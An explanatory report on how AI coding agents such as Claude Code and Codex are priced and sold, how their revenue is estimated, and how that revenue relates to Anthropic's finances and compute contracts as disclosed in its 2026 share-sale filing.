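# How revenue from AI coding products shapes the incentives of AI developers and the competition between them

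## What are AI coding products, and how do they earn money?

AI coding products are paid tools in which an artificial intelligence (AI) model writes, changes, tests or reviews software. The best known include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, and Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. The main buyers are programmers and their employers. Within about two years, these tools grew from a small business into a main source of income for some of the companies that train the most capable AI models of the day, called frontier models. These companies are known as developers or labs. How a developer charges for coding work affects what it gains from a stronger model.

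### From completing lines to carrying out tasks

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts code for millions of programmers, introduced Copilot in 2021. As a programmer typed, Copilot suggested how to finish the line or what the next few lines might be, and the programmer accepted the suggestion or kept typing. According to a press feature on the history of these tools, reposted by Digitpatrox, for a couple of years they could complete a few lines at most, and programmers always had to check the output.

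Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in February 2025. Boris Cherny, an employee, had started it as a side project, and engineers across the company were using it months before the release. Copilot and Cursor were already popular, but Claude Code was meant to write and debug code with less supervision, according to Ghaffary's *Surprise coding breakthrough that made Anthropic into an AI juggernaut*. OpenAI launched Codex the same year. Both are coding agents, which carry out a task over many steps and run commands themselves. By February 2026, Anthropic said, some users were letting Claude Code work for more than 45 minutes before they stopped it. A vice president of engineering at Spotify had at least four copies of it running on his laptop while Ghaffary interviewed him. Copilot and Cursor have since added agents too.

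An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model produces text, which may be an explanation, a piece of code or a request to run a command. The harness is ordinary software that carries out the request and passes the result back to the model. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* follows one request, to fix a bug in the part of a program that handles logins, through the steps it might take:

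1. The agent opens several files to find the relevant code.
2. It runs the project's existing tests, which are small programs that check whether the software behaves as intended, and sees which ones fail.
3. It edits the code and runs the tests again.
4. It corrects an error of style or form that another checking program has flagged, and runs the tests once more.
5. It saves the finished change to the project's history.

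Anthropic's Claude Code manual, *How Claude Code works*, describes this cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains that, in the simplest case, the cycle stops when the model's output indicates that the task is complete or that the model needs more information. The model can be wrong about this, so the programmer still inspects the result before using it.

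### Who sells them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each sell a coding agent that runs on their own models; Google's is called Antigravity. A company without a frontier model can rent one from its developer through an application programming interface (API). The company's software sends text to the developer's computers and receives the model's answer, and the developer charges by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. Cursor built its business largely this way, putting rented models inside an editor and charging programmers to use it.

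The developer and the reseller face different costs. Running a trained model to answer requests, called inference, uses computing capacity. A developer that sells its own tool pays for that capacity, while a reseller pays the API price, which normally includes a margin for the developer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a programmer pays $20 a month and uses inference that costs the developer $15 to provide and is priced at $30 through the API. If the programmer subscribes to the developer's tool, the developer makes $5. If the programmer subscribes to the reseller's tool, the reseller loses $10 and the developer makes $15.

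Microsoft, by contrast, owns a platform, GitHub Copilot, which offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as the Korean outlet Digital Today notes. It also owns one of the largest cloud businesses. An analyst at the research firm Forrester, quoted by 許 in a report for the financial news site cnyes, thinks a company can afford to sell coding tools cheaply to attract programmers if they go on to buy its computing power, memory and other services. Google can follow the same strategy with its own models.

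These roles overlap. Anthropic supplies models to Copilot and competes with it. It also depends on the cloud companies to reach customers. Sales through their marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Financial Express's summary of the prospectus for its planned public share sale. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Microsoft and Google could give their own competing products better terms or placement.

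### Subscriptions and payment by use

Companies have traditionally bought business software by the seat, at a fixed price for each employee who uses it. Some coding products are sold in a similar way. In 2026, Google introduced a subscription for programmers at about $100 a month. A flat price lets the buyer plan its spending, but the seller loses money on anyone whose use costs more than the fee. That risk was modest with line completion because a person's typing speed limited their use. The risk is greater with agents, which can run a model for an hour without any input from the user.

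A coding agent also uses far more tokens per task than a chat does. A chat answer may take a single call to the model, with perhaps 200 tokens of question and 800 of answer. An agent makes a new call at each step, and because the model retains nothing between calls, the harness resends the conversation so far, including the files and test reports it has collected. The prompt therefore grows with each step, and an agent might use its tools hundreds of times for one request, as OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains.

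In a hypothetical task where the first prompt holds 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the hundredth prompt holds 208,000 tokens. The hundred prompts total 10.9 million, roughly ten thousand times the chat answer. Two hundred steps would take 41.8 million, nearly four times as many. Developers commonly store the repeated text and charge less for it, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count. Even so, Anthropic states in its filing that its agentic products use more computing resources than its other products and that computing is its largest operating expense, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

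Sellers have responded by limiting use and charging for it by volume. 許 reports that Google capped the use of Antigravity within its subscriptions, then raised the caps after programmers complained that they ran out. Microsoft planned to bill more of Copilot's use by volume. Sridhar Ramaswamy, the chief executive of the data company Snowflake, told Fortune (2026) that software companies that rely on seat fees would struggle to justify them once agents did much of the work. Snowflake itself charges by consumption and sells a coding agent, so he was also arguing for his own business model. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from usage fees, under what it calls a "pay-for-intelligence" model, and expects that to continue.

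Charging by use shifts the risk of heavier use to the customer. When agents take more steps and use more tokens per task, the customer's bill and the developer's revenue both rise, an analyst explains in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. He calls that revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", meaning that customers tend to come back but many have not committed to doing so. Customers can also limit their use. Uber capped its engineers' use of Claude Code, and Meta told employees to be more selective about using AI, according to the newsletter The State of AI, which was relaying reports from The Information and Bloomberg.

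### Why coding sold first

Philip Walsh, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Fortune (2025) that coding was the "top use case" for AI at most businesses and often the first that large organisations pursued.

Buyers can check code more easily than most office work. A lawyer has to read a legal memo to check it, but a coding agent can run a program's tests itself and try again if they fail. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* advises users to make their checks as quantitative as they can, so that the model can verify more of its own work. Tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, so they reduce the need for human review but don't remove it. Automatic tests also help developers train models, which gives the models a further advantage in coding.

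The first users were technical people. Programmers take up new technology sooner than other professions, as Ghaffary observes, and they can install a tool on their own machines and judge within a day whether it helps. Much of their work already consists of text files and typed commands, which a language model can handle without a special interface. AI developers' choices also mattered. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, whom 許 also quotes, argues that Anthropic put its resources into coding while competitors were busy with images and video.

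Programmers are also expensive, so a small gain in their output can pay for a costly tool. Ramaswamy has put heavy use at more than $50,000 a year in AI tools for a highly productive engineer. Two press accounts of his remark disagree on how typical that is. Digital Today reports him as saying that such cases exist, and the other reports him as saying that the sum has become quite common. Either way, it is far above the average. *Cracking the Code*, a market study by the investment bank William Blair, projects that the average programmer will eventually pay roughly $2,000 a year.

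If an engineer costs her employer $250,000 a year and her work is worth exactly that, a $50,000 tool pays for itself when she produces 20% more work of equal value. If she produces 30% more, her employer gets $75,000 of extra work for $50,000. For an employee who costs $60,000, the same tool would have to raise output by 83% to break even. At William Blair's average of $2,000, the engineer would need to produce 0.8% more, or about four minutes' worth of work in an eight-hour day.

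Because the additional work must be "of equal value", code that nobody needed does not count towards the 20%, and the employer has to subtract the hours that colleagues spend reviewing and repairing what the agent wrote. The employer therefore has to estimate the gain, even though the tool's price is on the invoice.

### Run-rate revenue

Fast-growing young companies often report run-rate revenue instead of annual revenue. Run-rate revenue is what a company would earn in a full year if sales continued at the pace of a recent short period. Companies usually calculate it by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve, as the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) explains.

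Anthropic treats its two kinds of income separately. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, an analysis of the registration document that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator, gives the definition:

run-rate revenue = 13 × usage fees of the past 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, close to a year. Reuters Breakingviews had published the same formula in May 2026 from an unnamed source, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted. Anthropic therefore probably used it to calculate the run-rate figures it announced earlier that year, before the filing was public.

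Multiplying by 13 makes the run-rate sensitive to a single good month. For example, a company that normally collects $100 million in usage fees every 28 days and $20 million a month in subscriptions would have a run-rate of 13 × 100 + 12 × 20, or $1.54 billion. If one customer then rewrites all its software with agents and usage fees reach $150 million for a single period, the run-rate jumps to $2.19 billion, a rise of 42% on $50 million of additional sales. If usage then returns to normal, the company collects about $1.59 billion for the year, $600 million less than its peak run-rate. When sales keep growing, the run-rate instead understates what the company collects over the following year.

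Such large swings are possible in practice. Willison repeats a report from the news site Axios that an unnamed consultant claimed a client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month after failing to set usage limits. Nobody has confirmed the story. If it is true, that one customer's mistake would have added $6 billion to a run-rate based on the latest month, or $6.5 billion under Anthropic's formula if the spending consisted of usage fees within 28 days. Lasting growth is multiplied in the same way. Anthropic's run-rate rose by $10 billion during October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, and about $770 million more in usage fees over 28 days would be enough to produce that rise.

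Anthropic cautions in the filing that the measure is neither revenue under US accounting rules nor a forecast, and that it uses internal data that no outside party has verified.

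## How large is the revenue, and how reliable are the figures?

Almost all the published revenue figures for coding products are run-rates. They come from the companies that sell the products, from leaks to the press, or from outsiders who estimate revenue from other data.

Claude Code has the longest series of published revenue figures. In July 2025 Anthropic put the product's run-rate at over $200 million, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* gave nearly $400 million later that summer. vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code* reported that the figure had passed $1 billion by November, six months after the product's general release. In its next statement, when it raised $30 billion in February 2026, Anthropic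 said that the figure had passed $2.5 billion and more than doubled since the start of the year. Willison (2026) quotes this statement, and Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) also reports it. Analysts were still using that number months later, including PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) and, shortly before the public filing, Morningstar.

OpenAI had published no revenue figure for Codex by August 2026, according to Huxiu's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). Asplund (2026), of the research firm Sacra, puts Codex revenue at $1 billion in January 2026 in *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, so that figure must come from a leak or an estimate. Asplund also gives figures for Cursor. For GitHub Copilot, a survey of 100 large companies by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) measured use rather than revenue and found that about 70% of them had it, according to The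 Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

| Product | Date | Run-rate revenue | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | July 2025 | over $0.2bn | Company statement | The Decoder |
| Claude Code | Summer 2025 | nearly $0.4bn | Press report | VentureBeat |
| Claude Code | November 2025 | over $1bn | Company statement | vc.ru |
| Claude Code | February 2026 | over $2.5bn | Company statement | Willison, Axios |
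| Claude Code | End of March 2026 | over $6bn | Outside estimate | Huxiu |
| Claude Code | End of April 2026 | over $10bn | Outside estimate | Huxiu |
| Claude Code | June 2026 | over $14bn | Outside estimate | Huxiu |
| Claude Code | 10 August 2026 | $15.1bn | Outside estimate | Huxiu |
| Codex | January 2026 | $1bn | Leak or outside estimate | Asplund |
| Codex | 10 August 2026 | $8.8bn | Outside estimate | Huxiu |
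| Cursor | June 2025 | $0.5bn | Press report | The Decoder |
| Cursor | 2025 | $1bn | Outside estimate | Asplund |
| Cursor | Early 2026 | $2bn | Outside estimate | Asplund |
| GitHub Copilot | Around the start of 2026 | no revenue figure; about 70% of 100 large companies use it | Investor's survey | The Decoder |

### How outsiders make their estimates

All the estimates for spring and summer 2026 in the table come from TickerTrends, a data-tracking firm. Huxiu explains that TickerTrends extrapolates from Anthropic's February figure using its own data. If activity appears to have quadrupled since February, the estimate rises from $2.5 billion to $10 billion. Errors compound, so overstating growth by 5% a month would make the estimate 34% too high after six months. Data on activity alone would also miss the effect of price changes. Anthropic estimates that its price cuts lowered revenue by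 about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

The Codex estimate has a weaker basis. TickerTrends estimates OpenAI's annualised revenue from businesses and assumes that 45% of it comes from Codex. The result of $8.8 billion implies about $19.6 billion in business revenue. An assumed share of 30% would give $5.9 billion. TickerTrends also reported that Codex's revenue grew by 20.8% in four weeks, four times as fast as Claude Code's. With a fixed share, however, that is the estimated growth of all OpenAI's business revenue, so it can't show whether Codex grew faster than the rest.

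Other outside estimates differ. TickerTrends puts Claude Code alone at over $10 billion by the end of April, while Gartner's *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum* puts the whole market for enterprise coding agents at $9.8 billion to $11.0 billion in the same month. If both estimates covered the same customers, they would leave almost nothing for Cursor, which Asplund put at $2 billion earlier in the year. But they may cover different customers. Asplund attributes half of Claude Code's February revenue to enterprises, and if that still held in April, only about $5 billion of the TickerTrends figure would fall within Gartner's market. The estimates may also differ because of timing within April, when TickerTrends' figure rose by two-thirds.

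The summer figures are harder to reconcile. TickerTrends estimates that Claude Code's run-rate was almost flat, at over $14 billion in June and $14.35 billion on 27 July. Anthropic's total run-rate rose by more than $18 billion between the end of May and the end of July, to about $65 billion. If both are right, nearly all of the summer's growth came from other products and from customers who use Claude through the API. Alternatively, TickerTrends' estimate may be too low because it missed an increase in spending by existing Claude Code users. Anthropic has not published the figure needed to tell which explanation is correct.

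Anthropic's totals are easier to check. The company left the run-rate blank in the first public version of its S-1, as reported in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, but it included quarterly revenue. Second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion comes to $46 billion a year, close to the run-rate of about $47 billion at the end of May. Third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion comes to $68 billion a year, between the run-rates of about $65 billion in July and about $80 billion at the end of October. Anthropic's run-rate totals therefore look sound, although this comparison can't confirm its claims about Claude Code.

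### Coding's share of Anthropic's revenue

In February 2026, Claude Code accounted for $2.5 billion of Anthropic's $14 billion run-rate revenue, or about 18%. Both numbers come from the same company announcement, which makes this the firmest estimate of the share. Sacra's figures for the end of 2025, $1.25 billion and $9 billion, give 14%. TickerTrends' estimates give about 20% at the end of March, when Anthropic's total was around $30 billion, and 22% in late July. An error of 30% in the July estimate would move the share to 15% or 29%.

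Coding as a whole brings in more than the Claude Code figure. Huxiu notes that Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Cognition, another maker of coding agents, buy Claude through the API, so their payments count as API revenue instead. If Cursor spent half of its $2 billion run-rate on models, and half of that spending went to Anthropic, the extra $500 million would raise coding's share in February from 18% to 21%. If all of Cursor's revenue had gone to Anthropic, the share would have been 32%. Payments from Copilot, Cognition and companies that build their own coding tools on the API would raise either number.

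Some of the revenue from coding products is for uses other than coding. By June 2026, analysts, marketers and other office workers made up about a fifth of Codex's users, and OpenAI has since moved Codex into ChatGPT, where it shares a usage allowance with a tool for general office tasks. Anthropic's subscriptions cover both chat and Claude Code for one fee, so any revenue figure for Claude Code depends partly on how the company divides that fee.

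The S-1 divides revenue by how customers pay and does not appear to report coding revenue separately. According to Sacra, usage fees brought in $26.3 billion (79%) in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion (21%). Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* describe the same two categories, and none of the three accounts mentions a separate figure for coding. Claude Code's users pay in both ways, so neither category measures its revenue.

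Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. Investors would need separate figures for coding to test that.

### Dependence on a few customers

Anthropic disclosed that its five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue, or roughly $8.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, and that none accounted for more than 10%, Financial Express reports. In summer 2025, VentureBeat had already warned that Anthropic's revenue depended on two customers and that OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5 might draw customers away.

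Anthropic seems to be depending less on its five largest customers. According to Sacra, customers outside the top five generated 79% of third-quarter revenue, which leaves 21% for the five. Their share in the first half must have been about 29% for the nine-month average to be 25%, assuming that the same five companies led throughout. Their spending rose from an average of $2.4 billion a quarter in the first half to $3.6 billion in the third quarter, but other customers' spending grew faster.

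Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months, came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. These customers probably include other AI labs that train their models on Claude's answers, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic would lose this income if it fully enforced its rules.

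### The $34 billion market estimate

In November 2026 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that enterprises had spent $34.0 billion on AI coding that year, up 7.7 times from 2025. It estimated that Claude Code and Codex together took $24.0 billion, or about 70%, with Claude Code well ahead. Menlo surveyed nearly 400 US decision-makers who oversee more than $4 billion in AI spending, and combined their answers with a bottom-up analysis of the market (Rojas 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). Menlo invests in Anthropic, which it ranks first, and discloses this in its report.

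The growth claim depends on the starting figure. Growth of 7.7 times implies spending of about $4.4 billion in 2025. In its press release for the previous edition, Menlo Ventures (2025) gave $7.3 billion for "coding and developer tools", which would make the growth 4.7 times. SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?*, citing the same edition, gives $4 billion for coding and describes it as 55% of AI spending by company departments. Since $4 billion is 55% of $7.3 billion, the press release probably mislabelled the total for all departments as coding, which makes the lower starting figure more plausible.

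A bigger problem is that the 70% share seems to leave out GitHub Copilot and Google's Antigravity. Menlo puts independent coding companies, such as Cursor, Cognition and Lovable, at $10.1 billion. Adding the $24.0 billion for Claude Code and Codex gives $34.1 billion, which is about the whole market that the 70% share implies. But a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* names Copilot as the leading coding tool among large enterprises. Menlo may count Copilot under another heading, in which case the two companies hold 70% of a market that excludes one of the largest sellers of coding tools.

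TickerTrends' August estimates for Claude Code and Codex also add up to about $24 billion, but the match is probably a coincidence. TickerTrends estimated a run-rate, while Menlo estimated a year's spending by enterprises. The two products began 2026 with a combined run-rate of little more than $2 billion, so to collect $24 billion over the calendar year, they would have needed a run-rate far above $24 billion by the autumn. Market estimates often differ because they measure different things. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares figures for 2025 that range from Menlo's $37 billion for generative AI in US enterprises to Gartner's $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide.

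Because Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, its figures are worth comparing with those from firms with other interests. At the end of 2025, Menlo put Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on model APIs at 40% and OpenAI's at 27%. At about the same time, a16z, an investor in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share of its surveyed companies' spending on AI models at 56%. Each firm found that the developer it had invested in was ahead, although they surveyed different companies and a16z's measure was not limited to APIs. The a16z survey also found Anthropic ahead in software development, which is stronger evidence than Menlo's finding because it ran against a16z's financial interest.

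Payment records suggest a closer contest between the two companies as a whole. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, found that 43.8% of businesses paid Anthropic in September 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI, Big Technology reports. Ramp counted paying businesses, so a company that spent $20 had the same weight as one that spent $20 million.

Public code suggests that Claude Code has a large lead. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 83% of the agent output that Amplifying could identify on public GitHub to Claude Code. But the count understates Codex because it measures Codex by pull requests, each of which can contain several commits. It also leaves out private code, which is where most companies spend their money.

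### Sales through cloud companies

Anthropic and OpenAI also record sales through cloud companies differently, which distorts comparisons of their revenue. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* explains. Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the fee as an operating expense. In 2025 it made $2.16 billion of sales this way and paid about $351 million in fees, or 16 cents per dollar, by Reuters' calculation. At that rate, Anthropic would record a $100 sale as $100 in revenue and $16 in costs, while a company that reported revenue net of the fee would record $84. US accounting rules generally allow a seller to record the full price only if it controls the service before the customer receives it.

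The difference has grown. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to sales partners, including the cloud companies, were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. Subtracting that increase would reduce its revenue for the period by 17%, from $16.3 billion to $13.6 billion, compared with an equivalent reduction of 8% for 2025.

When Microsoft sells API access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, OpenAI counts only its own share of the sales as revenue. Asplund estimates that OpenAI's reported annual run-rate in February 2026 was $25 billion, and that it would have been about $35 billion if OpenAI had counted those sales in full. Asplund also estimates that OpenAI's share of those sales made up around 10% of the reported figure. These estimates imply that customers were paying Microsoft about $12.5 billion a year for OpenAI's models, of which OpenAI recorded about $2.5 billion.

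The difference in accounting explains only part of Anthropic's lead in the second quarter of 2026, when it had revenue of $11.6 billion and OpenAI had $6.7 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Huxiu cites. Raising OpenAI's revenue by Asplund's ratio of 35 to 25 brings it to $9.4 billion. Alternatively, subtracting all $2.7 billion in additional fees from Anthropic's revenue leaves $8.9 billion, though some of those fees belong to the first quarter. Either adjustment reduces Anthropic's lead from $4.9 billion to about $2.2 billion.

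## Does coding revenue pay for the development of stronger models?

Coding revenue can pay for stronger models in three ways. It can cover research costs directly, persuade investors to supply capital because they expect more revenue later, and help a developer get long compute contracts, which then oblige it to keep growing. Anthropic offers the best test because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) is dated 26 October, and an amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results. The accounts cover the whole company, so any figure for coding alone is an estimate.

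### Revenue and the cost of research

Before coding agents, Anthropic's revenue covered only a small share of its spending, and investors paid the rest. It took in $41 million in 2023 and spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure. In 2024 it took in $386 million and spent $2.52 billion, according to SmartAsset (2026). In 2025, the year Anthropic released Claude Code, revenue reached $4.59 billion, but compute alone cost $7.33 billion.

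Revenue caught up with costs in 2026. The table, in billions of dollars, combines figures from SmartAsset, Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) and Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Some quarterly figures were calculated by subtracting one published total from another.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result | Net result |
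|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.59 | 7.3 | −8.06 | −41.9 |
| First quarter 2026 | 4.73 | 3.4 | −1.67 | −14.4 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 11.56 | 5.6 | +0.97 | −66.3 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 16.96 | 9.9 | −0.57 | −23.3 |
| Nine months to September 2026 | 33.24 | 18.8 | −1.26 | −104.0 |

Revenue covered 36% of Anthropic's operating costs in 2025 and 96% in the first nine months of 2026. Those costs include research.

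Anthropic spends most of its compute budget on research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.4 billion, free access to Claude cost at most $0.6 billion, and training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude cost at least $5.9 billion. After paying for serving, sales partners and marketing, Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue, or about $10.8 billion. That covered the research compute and left about $4.8 billion towards salaries and other costs. A year earlier, it had kept 2 cents per dollar, or about $23 million, while research compute cost at least $1.2 billion.

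Claude Code probably brought in about 20% of Anthropic's revenue. At the company's average margin, that share would have contributed about $2.2 billion in the first half, equal to 36% of its spending on research compute. Including the coding companies that pay to use Claude might raise the share to 30% and the contribution to $3.2 billion, or 54% of that spending. Both contribution estimates may be too high, because agents use more compute than Anthropic's other products and so probably earn a lower margin.

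Timing also helped, because Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead and had ordered most of the capacity it used in early 2026 before Claude Code earned much. Demand then surged while capacity stayed fixed, and revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It fell to about $1.72 in the third quarter. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors a main cause of that quarter's loss was $5 billion of compute obtained through short-term commitments, which cost much more than multiyear contracts.

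Customers and researchers also compete for the same machines. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared resource and says that customer demand has consistently exceeded supply, so its researchers can't use the capacity it sells to programmers, even though the revenue pays for later research.

### Why the net loss is so much larger

Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the nine months is more than three times its revenue, but most of the loss involved no spending. The company had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, so do the notes, and the company must record the increase as a loss.

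Suppose an investor lends $1 billion through a note that converts into 100 million shares worth $10 each. If the shares rise to $50, the note is worth $5 billion and the company records a loss of $4 billion, although it has paid nothing. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because they own a smaller part of the company once the note converts.

*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the first half's $80.7 billion net loss to this effect. Mint puts the charge on the notes and related instruments at $94.3 billion for 2026. A $34 billion charge linked to fundraising likewise made up most of the 2025 net loss, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). Total computing costs for the first half of 2026 were only about a ninth of the net loss, so Business Today's *Anthropic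 IPO* (2026) can't be right to attribute the loss largely to them.

Cash flow is a better guide to whether the business pays for itself. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in the first half, while it spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital goods. One reason cash flow was positive despite the operating loss is that Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. Excluding share-based pay and non-cash gifts to charity, the company reported an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion. Operations brought in about $2.6 billion more in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026).

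### Capital from investors

In November 2026 Anthropic sold new shares to the public for about $79.4 billion. Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion at the same price. After fees, Anthropic expected $104.8 billion from the two sales, about three times its revenue for the previous nine months and sixteen times the cash its operations had generated.

Investors had already committed some of this money. Google's $10 billion purchase reduces what it owed under an earlier agreement, and the chipmaker AMD's $2.5 billion counts towards a previous commitment. Revenue also recurs, unlike the proceeds of a share sale. At the third quarter's pace, customers pay Anthropic $104.8 billion every 18 or 19 months, though Anthropic spends nearly all of it on running the business.

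Anthropic has so far spent little of its investors' money. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June, according to Business Today. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion still on hand, which would put spending at about $10 billion. Tully gives $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, which would put it at about $19 billion. On either count, investors paid for most of the research up to 2025, and customers paid for most of it in 2026. The new capital is mainly for compute that Anthropic hasn't yet received.

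Fast-growing revenue helped to attract that capital. In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, or 27 times its run-rate revenue. The November share price implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, or 19 times run-rate revenue. The valuation quadrupled while run-rate revenue grew almost sixfold, so revenue growth can account for the whole increase. CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that some investors lowered their valuation from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion after Anthropic disclosed financial details at an investor event.

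A rough calculation suggests that extra revenue raises about as much money through one share sale as it contributes directly over two years. At 19 times run-rate revenue, an extra $1 billion of run-rate revenue adds $19 billion to the valuation. Anthropic sold about 7% of itself in November, and selling the same stake at the higher valuation would raise an extra $1.3 billion. At the first half's margin, the same $1 billion of revenue leaves about $660 million a year for research and other costs. Investors don't actually apply a fixed multiple, and they also pay for the prospect of markets other than coding.

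Some investors supply capital on condition that Anthropic buys their compute. In November 2025, Microsoft invested up to $5 billion as part of a deal in which Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*.

### Contracts for compute

At the end of 2025, Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, not counting leased equipment, were about $55 billion. In the November 2026 amendment to its filing, its purchase commitments and leases totaled $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing. Mint reports that a later version of the filing listed $900.9 billion, plus $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without fixed sums.

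Seven contracts that Tom's Hardware lists account for up to $637 billion.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161.2bn | five-year leases | Only on default |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5bn | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | at least $114.5bn | 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110bn | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
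| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
| Nscale | up to $44.6bn | 2033 | Only if Nscale breaks the contract or misses its targets |
| Lambda | about $41.3bn | 2034 | Mainly if Lambda fails to secure a site or deliver |

If sales were weak, Anthropic could get out of only the SpaceXAI contract. If it spends less with Google than it promised, it has to pay the difference, and the Amazon contract has similar terms, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The Nscale and Lambda contracts also have conditions, but these protect Anthropic against late or missing capacity, not against having too few customers.

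On this reading, Anthropic can't choose to cancel about $517 billion (81%) of the $637 billion in the seven contracts. Tully counts 70% of a similar total as non-cancellable, probably because he leaves out Nscale and Lambda. The other $258 billion or so of the $895 billion probably includes long leases on data centres, since the $895 billion runs to 2045 and the seven contracts end by 2036. If the $895 billion includes the seven contracts in full, Anthropic must pay between 58% and 87% of it even if growth disappoints, depending on the terms of the other agreements.

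Anthropic's compute commitments require it to pay more than $70 billion within 12 months and over $450 billion in total by 2030, Business Today reports. After the first year, that leaves at least $380 billion to pay over a little more than three years, or about $117 billion a year. In the first nine months of 2026, compute spending equaled 57% of revenue. To keep that ratio, Anthropic would need about $207 billion in revenue a year, three times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

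Suppose instead that revenue stays at $68 billion a year, costs other than compute stay at about $30 billion, and Anthropic cancels no contracts and raises no more money. It would fall short by about $32 billion in the first year and $80 billion each year after that. Its $132 billion of cash in September and the $105 billion from the November share sales would cover the shortfall until about the spring of 2030. Leaving the SpaceXAI contract, which costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, would make the money last longer.

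Missing its revenue targets would still be expensive for Anthropic. The company may cover some of its lease payments by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes. The interest rate on the notes rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), which relays a Fortune report. On the full $42 billion, the increase would cost about $1.7 billion a year. The notes could then also convert into shares at 85% of the market price, so $850 of debt would buy shares worth $1,000.

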